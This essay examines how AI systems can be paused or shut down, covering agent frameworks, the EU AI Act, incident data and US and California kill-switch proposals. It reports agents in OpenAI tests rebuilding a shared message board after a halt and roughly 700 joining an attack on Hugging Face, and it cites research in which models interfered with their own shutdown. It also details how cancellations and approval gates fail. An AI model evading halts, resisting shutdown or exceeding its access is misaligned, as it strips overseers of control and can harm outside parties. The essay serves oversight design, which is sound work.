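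Keyword detection is harder to build than a button, because the software has to distinguish a request to leave from other uses of the same word. When the meaning is unclear, the provider could end the session and save the conversation, so that a user who did not mean to leave can return to it. Under Article 16, users can copy or delete their chat history.

The draft was narrower, applying the exit duty only to "emotional companionship services", a term it left undefined, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. The final Article 13 instead requires the provider to intervene, for example by offering help, and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. If a user in crisis asks to exit, the provider can meet both duties by ending the conversation and still contacting that person.

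The measures also require a provider that discovers a major safety risk to take steps such as limiting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records. The provider must notify users before it stops providing a service. If advance notice is impossible, it must announce the stop promptly.

Makers of ordinary consumer software often decide whether to include an off switch. Mozilla added one for AI to its Firefox browser in version 148, released on 24 February 2026. Its chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, called AI "something people can easily turn off" (The Hacker News, 2026). Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* describes a setting called "Block AI enhancements" that switches off current and future generative AI features, along with reminders to use them. Users can instead block individual features, such as translation, link previews or the sidebar chatbot. Their choices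 remain in place after updates.

According to Mozilla's *How to turn off AI features in Firefox*, the switch applies to newer AI features but not to the older machine learning that browsers use to classify, rank or personalise. A user who wants no automated ranking could easily think she had turned it off.

Only 1 per cent of Firefox users had turned on the full block on AI features, and another 3 per cent had switched off some of them, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. Enzor-DeMeo says having the choice matters more than how many people use it.

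The figures do not distinguish people who are happy with the features from people who ignore them or have never found the setting. The figures may also be too low. Mozilla tracks the switch through telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends back, according to one of the company's engineering tickets. If the 1 per cent comes from that data, it leaves out people who have disabled telemetry, who may be more likely than others to block AI. Mozilla could learn whether people can find the switch by asking a sample of users to turn off AI and counting how many succeed.

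Other products give users less control. PPC Land, a marketing news site, contrasts Firefox with YouTube, which faced a backlash over automatic translation that users had no clear way to opt out of.

### Who can do the work during a pause?

A pause is practical only if someone or something else can take over. Suppose the retail chain had six recruiters reading CVs when it bought the ranking tool, but now has only two, and they have worked from ranked lists for three years. Even if the pause button works well, managers may be unwilling to use it because the two recruiters may not be able to handle the CVs without the tool.

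If staff can now handle only 40 applications a day by hand instead of 120, the backlog formula gives 1,600 applications waiting after the same ten-day pause, and clearing them takes 16 days. Loss of skill is harder to notice than loss of staff, because recruiters may read as fast as before but judge applications less well. They may not know the selection criteria if these exist only in the tool's settings.

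This also affects the decision to pause. Article 26(5) requires only a reason to suspect a risk, but a manager who would have to cancel a month's interviews will probably want much stronger evidence. Keeping enough trained staff is therefore part of being able to comply.

Another tool can do some of a paused system's work. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of the security company Keeper Security advises organisations to list which critical processes use AI models, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems are connected to them. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, recommends lining up alternative models. The AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for contingency processes to handle failures in high-risk third-party AI systems.

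A second tool is no help if it depends on the same model as the first. Two recruitment products that relied on Fable 5 would both have lost it on 12 June. A tool built on a different model may score CVs differently, so if the chain switches tools halfway through a hiring round, it should rescore all 400 applications to hold everyone to the same standard.

ITPro reports that 79 per cent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. This is a vendor's survey, and it does not measure how well organisations cope after a shutdown. But an organisation that has never tested the shutdown is unlikely to have tested its fallback properly.

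The retail chain could test its fallback by switching the ranking tool off for a real vacancy and having recruiters draw up the shortlist by hand. It should measure how many applications they get through in a day and how often a second reader agrees with them. It should also check that they can find the selection criteria, contact details and unfinished cases without the tool. Repeating the exercise twice a year would keep recruiters in practice. If they can manage for only three days, the chain can arrange temporary staff or a second tool in advance, in case a repair takes ten days.

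## What does stopping mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps using software tools or devices. It often works through several programs at once, some on other companies' computers, and stopping one program may leave the others running.

Closing the chat window may not stop an AI agent or the tasks it has started. In many products the agent runs on a server and the window only shows its progress. By the time the user closes the window, the agent may have started other agents, scheduled a job for the next morning or sent messages that people will act on. It may also have obtained credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, that stay valid after the session ends.

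Even a deliberate halt can fail to keep new agents from repeating what the stopped ones did. In 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had credentials for a shared software store and turned it into a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the store. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new agents evidently still had the access they needed.

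### Where a halt can act

| Where the halt acts | Who controls it | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The model's generation | The model's provider, and the user through a stop button | Tool actions the model has already requested |
| The program that runs the agent | Whoever hosts it, either the provider or the deployer | Tools in mid-action, helpers on other machines, scheduled jobs |
| Tool permissions | The deployer's administrator, within the provider's settings | Requests already sent, and helpers with separate permissions |
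| Credentials | The deployer's IT staff and the services that issued them | Requests already accepted, and keys that work until they expire |
| Outside services | The supplier, bank or email company | Everything the agent does elsewhere |
| Computing infrastructure | The cloud company or data-centre operator | Copies on other machines, and orders that others are already filling |

Stopping the model's generation is the easiest kind of stop to build. A language model produces its output piece by piece, and software can interrupt it after any piece. But a separate program carries out the agent's actions by executing the tool instructions in that output. Stopping generation prevents new instructions but does not cancel those already sent to the program.

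The separate program runs the agent in a loop, passing instructions to tools and results back to the model. Developers usually build it with a ready-made framework. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks using small programs that contained no AI model, only a tool that wrote to a log when it took effect. In every framework, he found at least one set-up in which the tool took effect after the program had reported a cancellation. Much depended on how the developer had written the tool. Python tools that regularly hand control back to the framework stopped cleanly where he tested them, while tools on a separate thread ran until they finished. Someone pressing a stop button can't see which kind of tool is running.

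The standards that connect agents to tools and to each other also offer little assurance that work will stop. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work", as Zhan and colleagues found in its documentation. The A2A protocol, which links agents to one another, has no command for cancelling everything, so an operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, passes a cancellation only to tools that support it. It logs an ending for every action that began, so a person can at least see what finished.

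Withdrawing tool permissions blocks future actions whatever the model generates. Perez calls this a soft stop, and calls revoking an agent's identity and authorisations a hard stop. Revoking credentials works even on services that the deployer does not run. However, some services check only a key's expiry date and will accept a revoked key until it expires. If the agent's helpers have their own keys, IT staff must revoke those too.

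An outside service can halt an agent without help from its owner. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez. But a service can only block requests sent to it. If a supplier blocks a purchasing agent's account, the agent can keep placing orders with other suppliers.

Switching off the machine the agent runs on is like a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately. It may destroy the record of what the agent was doing, and a scheduler on another machine may restart the agent.

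The deployer has to choose how much to halt as well as where. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home service in which an assistant read a device schedule with a wrong entry. An alert flagged the faulty schedule 15 seconds after the assistant began answering requests. By then, seven wrong commands had typically reached a lamp, and 13 more followed without intervention. Blocking the schedule at its source prevented none of the 13, because the assistant had already read it. Shutting down the assistant prevented all 13 but left users without answers. Blocking every device command also prevented them, but it also stopped a separate automation that had never read the schedule.

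The researchers' own control system kept a record of which agents had read what, and used it to block all 13 commands while leaving the automation running. However, the assistant could no longer give correct answers because the bad entry was in its memory. The method depends on an up-to-date record. In a stress test with 63 agents, the central log fell far behind, and only 1 of 22 runs was free of harmful actions after the alert.

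Emptying a queue is rarely enough either. In seven other test workflows, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when a late alert arrived. The other 75 would have come from work that had not started.

### Pressing stop on a purchasing agent

Suppose the retail chain is fitting out a new shop and gives a purchasing agent 30 orders to place, each worth €500. The agent divides them among three helper agents, each with its own suppliers. The purchasing agent also schedules a job for seven the next morning to reorder anything still missing. The buyer who oversees the purchasing agent then notices that the shelves are the wrong size and presses stop.

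| State of the order | Orders | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a helper's list | 14 | Cancel it at no cost |
| On its way to a supplier, one from each helper | 3 | Find out whether it arrived |
| Accepted but not dispatched | 6 | Ask the supplier to cancel, for a 10 per cent fee |
| Delivered | 5 | Return it, for €40 carriage |
| Already cut to size | 2 | Nothing, because the sale is final |

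The 14 waiting orders, the three on their way and the morning job are still in progress. The other 13 orders have passed what Khan calls the commit point, after which the tool cannot undo an action by itself. The buyer can cancel before that point, but afterwards she can only compensate, which means taking a second action that offsets the first. The other party usually has to agree to it.

In this example, compensation costs €300 in cancellation fees and €200 in shipping, and the two final orders lose €1,000. The three orders on their way could add as much as €150 more, if they all arrived and the suppliers agree to cancel them. Even a perfect stop at this moment costs between €1,500 and €1,650.

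The result is worse if the button stops only the main agent. The helpers already have their lists, so they place the other 14 orders. Cancelling those adds another €700 in fees, even if the buyer catches every one before dispatch. At seven o'clock, the scheduled job reorders most of the fittings because her cancellations have left them missing.

The stop control should first block new orders from the main agent and all its helpers, then end the helpers and delete the scheduled job. Next, it should look up the three uncertain orders in the suppliers' records. Compensation comes last, and the buyer needs her own login for it because revoking the agent's credentials also prevents the agent from cancelling anything. Until the suppliers' records show what happened to the three orders, the screen should list them as "unconfirmed", because listing them as cancelled would report a result that hasn't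 been checked, as a stop button does when it only records the click.

Resuming the job can also repeat actions the agent has already completed, because some frameworks restart an interrupted step from its beginning. Khan found that one of them, LangGraph, repeated an action completed before a pause for approval, in both its Python and JavaScript versions. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and did not repeat it. The purchasing agent could give every order a unique number and use suppliers whose systems reject duplicates, so that a repeated request does not lead to a second delivery.

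### What products offer and how people use it

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others, Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, ran autonomously with no documented way to stop them. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a company with one faulty purchasing agent might have to halt its customer service agent too.

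The index relies on public material and correspondence with developers, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments, so some agents may have stop features that it does not list. The researchers also did not test the agents, so a documented stop may leave as much running as in Khan's tests.

Products also differ in when they ask for approval. Agents that work through a command line, such as coding agents, tend to ask before they edit files or run commands. Browser agents tend to ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying, if they ask at all. Five of the 30 agents have a "watch mode" in which a person follows critical actions live. Staufer and colleagues found that users of another five cannot easily intervene between sending a request and receiving the result. V7 Labs' agents had the same limitation until February 2026. Users had to wait for a run to finish before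 trying again, and complex tasks could take five to ten minutes, according to the company's product announcement, *Stop Button* (2026).

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use such controls, based on millions of interactions with the company's models. Some took place in its coding agent, Claude Code, and others through the interface that other businesses use to build agents. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent among those with around 750 sessions.

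More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic infers that, as they gain experience, people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* offers a less favourable reading, that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The data fit both readings. An agent that no longer stops for approval gives its user more to interrupt, and experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it.

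People most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted these reasons, and the study did not measure how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented. The interruptions are evidence that people will use a stop control that is close at hand, mostly to guide the agent's routine work.

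### Can an agent satisfy Article 14?

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU AI Act, but Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, while an agent that searches for job applicants, ranks them and writes to them would be.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is hard to establish over AI agents. The provision assumes that overseers can follow a system's behaviour in real time and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work faster than people can read, start further agents and act for reasons that nobody fully understands. The paper also argues that someone must specify a kill switch's triggers in advance, which is difficult when an agent faces a new situation. Returning to an earlier state fails when the agent has done something irreversible.

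They also believe that the Act does not require deployers to use the oversight measures. *In Principle* rejects this view. A provider that builds its agent on another company's model may not receive enough information about that model to explain the agent's behaviour to an overseer.

The point about triggers is weaker than the rest because it applies to switches that trip automatically, while point (e) requires a control that a person can use. The buyer could press stop without having predicted the wrong shelf size. The objection about irreversible actions is much stronger, because two of her orders could not have been recalled even with a better stop button.

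One reply is that the provider can supply the necessary control before the agent acts. Perez compares this with a speed limit for trains, which can keep the braking distance safe even though no rule can shorten it. The equivalents for an agent are narrow permissions and approval points, where the agent must wait for a person's decision. A recruitment agent might be free to read applications and draft messages but unable to reject anyone until a recruiter agrees. The recruiter then has to understand the proposed rejection and the evidence for it, but doesn't have to follow every step the agent took.

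This reply depends on approval points working, and Khan found a serious flaw in how existing frameworks implement them. Agents often carry out several actions in the same step. In all five frameworks that offered approval before an action, a request for approval paused only its own branch of the work, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead. The recruitment agent could, for example, offer a candidate's interview slot to someone else while waiting for permission to reject her. If the recruiter then said no, the slot would already be gone.

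To find out when this happens, he generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request took effect during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. He also had AI models run agents on unmodified frameworks, using tasks that gave the models an opportunity to combine actions in this way. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear.

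Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through before it affects anything. In his tests it blocked all the failures he had measured and added about a millisecond to each change. It can block only actions that go through it, so a tool that could reach the mail server directly would bypass it. A provider relying on approval points to satisfy Article 14 would need to show that no action can bypass them.

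Narrow permissions answer only part of the objection. Individually harmless actions can add up to harm, and a recruiter who sees only the last step may miss how the agent arrived at it. For some agents, the provider may be unable to find permissions narrow enough to oversee but wide enough to be useful. Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work independently. For a high-risk use, though, the Act puts the oversight requirement first, so an agent that nobody can oversee effectively should not be on the market for that purpose.

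### How often should an agent ask?

Requiring the buyer to approve every action would give her the most control in theory, but she would probably start approving requests unread, like the recruiter with 380 held emails. If each of the 30 orders takes 12 actions, such as searching a catalogue, comparing prices and filling in a form, she would receive 360 requests, nearly all of them about steps that change nothing.

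The rise in automatic approval is consistent with this kind of fatigue but does not prove it. Anthropic did not measure whether people turn the requests off because they are tired of them, have come to trust the agent, or prefer to work that way.

The company nevertheless argues against laws that would require approval of every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It sells agents and benefits when they work with fewer interruptions. Its evidence also comes mainly from programming, where a user can test the result before releasing it, a protection that a job applicant who has already been rejected does not have. The argument about friction is still sound, and Article 14 does not generally require approval of each action.

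Agents could make far fewer requests if they asked for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic used Claude to classify a sample of nearly a million tool actions by agents that businesses had built on its models, and only 0.8 per cent were classified as irreversible. At that rate, an agent would ask eight times in 1,000 actions. However, Claude could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and about half the actions were in software engineering. Purchasing and recruitment agents would have to ask more often, because they mostly place orders and write to people.

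The buyer could approve the full list of 30 orders, with dimensions, before the agent places any of them. The agent would then ask again only before a purchase she could not cancel. A spending limit of €2,500 between reviews would have stopped it after five orders, even if she wasn't paying attention. For the remaining actions, she can rely on watching and interrupting if the agent works slowly enough for her to notice a fault and press stop before much has happened.

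### Controls that do not need the model's cooperation

Perez reviews research in which some models interfered with their own shutdown during tests. Instructing a model to stop is therefore unreliable, because it depends on the component that may be at fault. Even a model that does not resist shutdown can misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long task.

Pauses that the model itself starts have the same weakness. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. In one of Khan's tasks, a Claude model looked up the relevant information but, in 20 of 100 runs, did not make the cancellation the task called for. This kind of caution can prevent mistakes, but an overseer can't rely on it when it appears in only some runs.

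Permissions, credentials and an external gate work regardless of what the model generates, as long as the agent cannot change them. The purchasing agent's account should therefore not have permission to raise its own spending limit, issue new keys or edit the list of actions that need approval. Its helpers should have no more permissions than the agent that started them, and their keys should expire when the job ends.

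## Who may order a stop, and how often does one happen?

The recruiter can stop the ranking tool because the retail chain has given her that job. A rejected applicant, a regulator or the company that runs the underlying model might notice a fault before she does, but it is much less clear which of them could stop the tool.

Perez divides the problem into four questions: what someone can technically interrupt, and with what side effects (technical affordances); who has the authority to order an interruption (interruption authority); what evidence is enough to justify it (epistemic triggers); and whose knowledge counts when people disagree about that evidence (epistemic standing).

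Aviation has answers to all four. In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes. Keeping the planes on the ground was technically simple, and the order let those already in the air continue to their next planned landing. A statute allowed the agency to act without going to court first. It acted within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, though the Chinese and European regulators had acted a day or two earlier. Regulators also don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word, because airlines employ their own engineers and must report problems, and independent investigators examine accidents. The agency lifted the ban in November 2020, after a directive specified the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly again.

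### Seven binding rules in forty instruments

Perez looked for stop requirements in forty AI laws, standards and company policies. He counted a requirement as binding if it lets a public authority order a halt, makes a company carry one out, or requires a system to have a way to halt. Only seven of the forty documents had a binding requirement: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law.

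The number is low partly because of how he counted. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Counting them as one entry gives seven out of 28, or a quarter, instead of just over a sixth. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, but regulators have used road-safety powers to stop AI systems. For example, California suspended the permits of Cruise's driverless taxis after one dragged a pedestrian.

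Some of the seven have little to do with dangerous systems. The Californian act requires a provider to revoke a business's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the business has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law are aimed at a system in operation.

Most of the other 33 instruments don't address halting, and the rest only recommend it or include it as a voluntary commitment. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit in their safety policies to delay or withhold development or release in certain circumstances, but none of the policies provides for halting a model that is already running.

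### Who may order what

| Provision | Who acts | What they can order or must do | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | Require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and step in if it fails to | A finding that a non-compliant system presents a risk |
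| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | The Commission's discretion |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Request an emergency shutdown, which the recipient must carry out unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | Minister of Science and ICT | Order an operator to end or correct a violation | An investigation that finds a breach |
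| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | Developers and providers, and the competent state agency | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the agency can require suspension or recall | A serious incident |
| China, generative AI measures (2023), Articles 14 and 21 | Provider, then regulators | The provider must stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service | Illegal content, then a refusal to correct or serious circumstances |
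| China, human-like AI measures (2026), Articles 24 and 30 | Provider, then regulators | The provider must limit or stop the service, and regulators can order it to stop | A major security threat, then a refusal to correct or serious circumstances |

In the EU, no public authority can use the stop control that Article 14 requires. An authority can stop a running system only by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling a system's use. The operator may have up to 15 working days to comply. The ranking tool can send 380 rejections in little more than an hour, so a recall is useful against a persistent fault but too slow to stop errors made in a single night. Article 82 extends similar powers to systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A provider that ignores a Commission measure under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15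 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also specifies who must inform whom, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A vendor that rebrands a high-risk system becomes its provider, so the duty to act can pass to a company that is less able to stop the system than the original firm, which may still be running it.

Under Korea's older act, any agency head can request an emergency shutdown, but the minister can only recommend that companies build the means to perform one. A company might therefore receive a request it must obey but has no way to carry out. The newer act, in force since January 2026, doesn't close this gap. It requires operators of high-impact AI to assign people to oversee it, but mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research on the subject.

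Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete of the national laws. The authority can intervene without waiting for the provider to fail. Systems already running when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time the authority can suspend a system that poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

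The Chinese rules mainly concern content and services. Unless another law prescribes a penalty, regulators start with a warning, public criticism or an order to make corrections, and suspend a service if the company refuses or the case is serious. Under the 2026 measures they may also impose fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if people's lives or health have been harmed.

Most of these laws leave much of the judgement to the company with the most to lose from a stop. An EU deployer must suspend a risky system, for example, but it looks for risks by following instructions that the provider wrote. Perez found only two triggers that depend on danger rather than a breach of the rules and that an authority can assess for itself: imminent harm in Korea's older act and the risk of serious harm in Vietnam's transitional rule. Outsiders have little power to stop a system. A rejected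 applicant who suspects that the ranking tool breaks the EU Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, which need only take her complaint into account.

### What stopped 241 harmful systems

To find out how often stops happen, Perez turned to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms run by a non-profit organisation. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents, dating back to 2003. He used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and coded the other 1,400. In 187 of these the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. No stop occurred in 972 of them, or 80 per cent. In the other 241, something did interrupt the system:

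| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A built-in technical stop, acting in real time | 32 |

Microsoft's 2016 decision to take its chatbot Tay offline, within a day of its first racist posts, belongs in the first row. A Brazilian court's order halting facial recognition in the São Paulo metro belongs in the third.

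Financial Express was wrong to report that the 80 per cent figure means those systems had "no usable stop". Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing.

The totals also make the line between a stop and a late reaction look clearer than it is. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop. Perez therefore coded no stop when a shopping mall took its security robots out of use days after one ran into a small child. But he counted Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, even though one of its cars had already killed a pedestrian.

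The 32 technical stops are weak evidence of whether stop buttons work. If the recruiter halts the ranking tool before any emails go out, there may be no harm for anyone to report. The database includes near-harms but doesn't label them consistently, so nobody can tell how many successful stops are missing from it. It also over-represents recent and highly visible incidents such as deepfakes. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes reported incidents, and the rate for all faulty AI systems could be quite different.

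### Missing authority or missing technology?

For the 632 incidents that lacked a stop, Perez asked what was missing. In 506 it was authority, meaning that the technical means existed but nobody had the legal power or duty to use them. In 126 someone would have had to develop the technology. The pattern reverses for physical harms and for autonomous systems:

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
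|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems with no agency | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

In 2016, a Tesla lacked the technology to stop in time when its Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and that American courts kept using despite evidence of racial bias. This example is debatable because Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS and allowed judges to keep using it, with some cautions. Arguably, the court had the authority to stop the software and chose not to, which would put the case among the 340.

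The finding about autonomous systems is weaker evidence about software agents than it looks, because only six of the 30 cases that lacked the technology involved software agents like the retail chain's purchasing agent. Fifteen involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Perez also did not plan this breakdown in advance.

Autonomous systems were stopped most often, in 32 per cent of incidents, compared with 23 per cent for systems that assist a decision and 18 per cent for the rest. This may be because authorities are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous, but the data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Autonomy was also among the hardest features to code reliably.

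Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each code all 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. They agreed in 91 per cent of cases on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80 per cent on what stopped the system, and in 60 per cent on whether a stop had been feasible. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 respectively. Kappa tends to look low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here.

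Perez settled the disagreements himself or by rules he had registered in advance, most of which worked against his thesis. He also checked 24 incidents on which the models agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult, and changed the coding of five, so two models can make the same mistake. But of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and nobody altered, 83 per cent had no stop, so the main result doesn't depend on how he settled the disagreements.

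The classification of the 506 cases as missing authority is less certain. One coding rule automatically put harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, in this category, because the main gap was taken to be the lack of a legal duty to remove the material. However, Perez also recorded that platforms can't reliably screen out such content beforehand, which is a technical gap. Both models cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Moving all 249 to the technical category would cut the share of missing authority from 80 to 41 per cent. This is an extreme test, because removal laws would help in many of these cases, but it shows how much the headline result depends on one rule.

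### Proposals in Congress

No US law specifically about AI lets officials halt a running system. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June relied on export controls, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September has no provision for stopping anything.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a proportionate response to a defined type of incident, from slowing an AI system to shutting it down. The developer would have to preserve the model and its operating records. Developers above certain thresholds of computing power and revenue would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July with one cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran, and ITPro describes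 it as bipartisan.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, after which the company could go to a federal appeals court. Perez points out that the bill sets neither a time limit for the shutdown nor conditions for ending it. It also lets the Secretary act only after an incident, which could be too late if the harm spreads quickly. The House sent the bill to a subcommittee, and Congress had not passed it by early October.

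Two bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September, senators blocked an attempt to fast-track one of them, and eight days later Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House. ITPro said it might be months before any of these proposals became law.

### California's emergency power

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. On 18 September 2026 he signed Executive Order N-9-26. Financial Express reported that the order called for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms and for continuing independent checks that they work.

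California's recommendations, published on 18 November, would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

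Accounts differ on what would trigger a shutdown. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, describes the trigger as compelling evidence that a catastrophe is imminent or that there is a serious risk of losing human control. CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* also includes developers that are unable to do so. Waiting for a company to refuse or fail would delay a shutdown, but it would let the people who know the system best try to contain it first.

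An order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened.

None of this is binding until the legislature acts. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. They were not due back in Sacramento until 7 December, which left them about two weeks. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

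### How an official shutdown differs from a stop control

The recruiter can press stop without proof that anything is wrong. The halt takes seconds, affects one employer and is easy to reverse. An official who wants to shut down a frontier model first needs evidence that meets a legal test, and then depends on the developer to carry out the order. The shutdown removes the model from every product built on it at the same time.

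The two kinds of stop can also interfere with each other. If officials shut down the model underneath the ranking tool, the tool may fail after scoring 200 of the 400 applications, and the officials won't know about the emails waiting in its queue. The provider therefore has to make sure that the tool halts in the same orderly way when it loses the model as when someone presses the button.

The recruiter's button leaves the model running for every other customer, so it would not stop a model whose agents were attacking computer networks.

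### The case for a public power, and the objections

The best argument for letting a public authority order a stop is that the developer usually knows more than anyone else about its model's dangers but loses the most money if the model is stopped. Other people share the risk but have no say in the decision. In July, for example, Hugging Face could defend its own computers but could not shut down the agents attacking them.

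Governments also intervene without a dedicated law, using powers meant for other purposes. In June the US government disclosed no specific national-security finding to support its order against Anthropic's models. A statute could require officials to give reasons and let a court review them. Anthropic opposed the order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

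Perez's incident study supports only part of this case. For the physical harms and autonomous systems closest to the catastrophes these proposals address, the missing element was usually the technology to stop the system. A power to order a halt does little in these cases unless developers must also build and maintain a way to carry it out. Both the AI Kill Switch Act and the Californian recommendations include such a duty.

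One objection is that the triggers are too vague. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Two crashes are plain evidence against an aircraft, but a "serious risk" of losing control of a model is a prediction, and experts may disagree about it. Orders based on vague grounds can also be challenged in court. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months, and a judge blocked the order because it assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect.

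The drilling ban was costly as well. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A model shutdown could disrupt many more businesses, and small companies are especially exposed because they are more likely to depend on a single model, according to Guccione of Keeper Security, quoted by ITPro. California's "least restrictive measure" rule would limit the damage if officials could, for example, block only a model's hacking functions. Perez would also require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service during an interruption, enough to triage patients or authorise payments.

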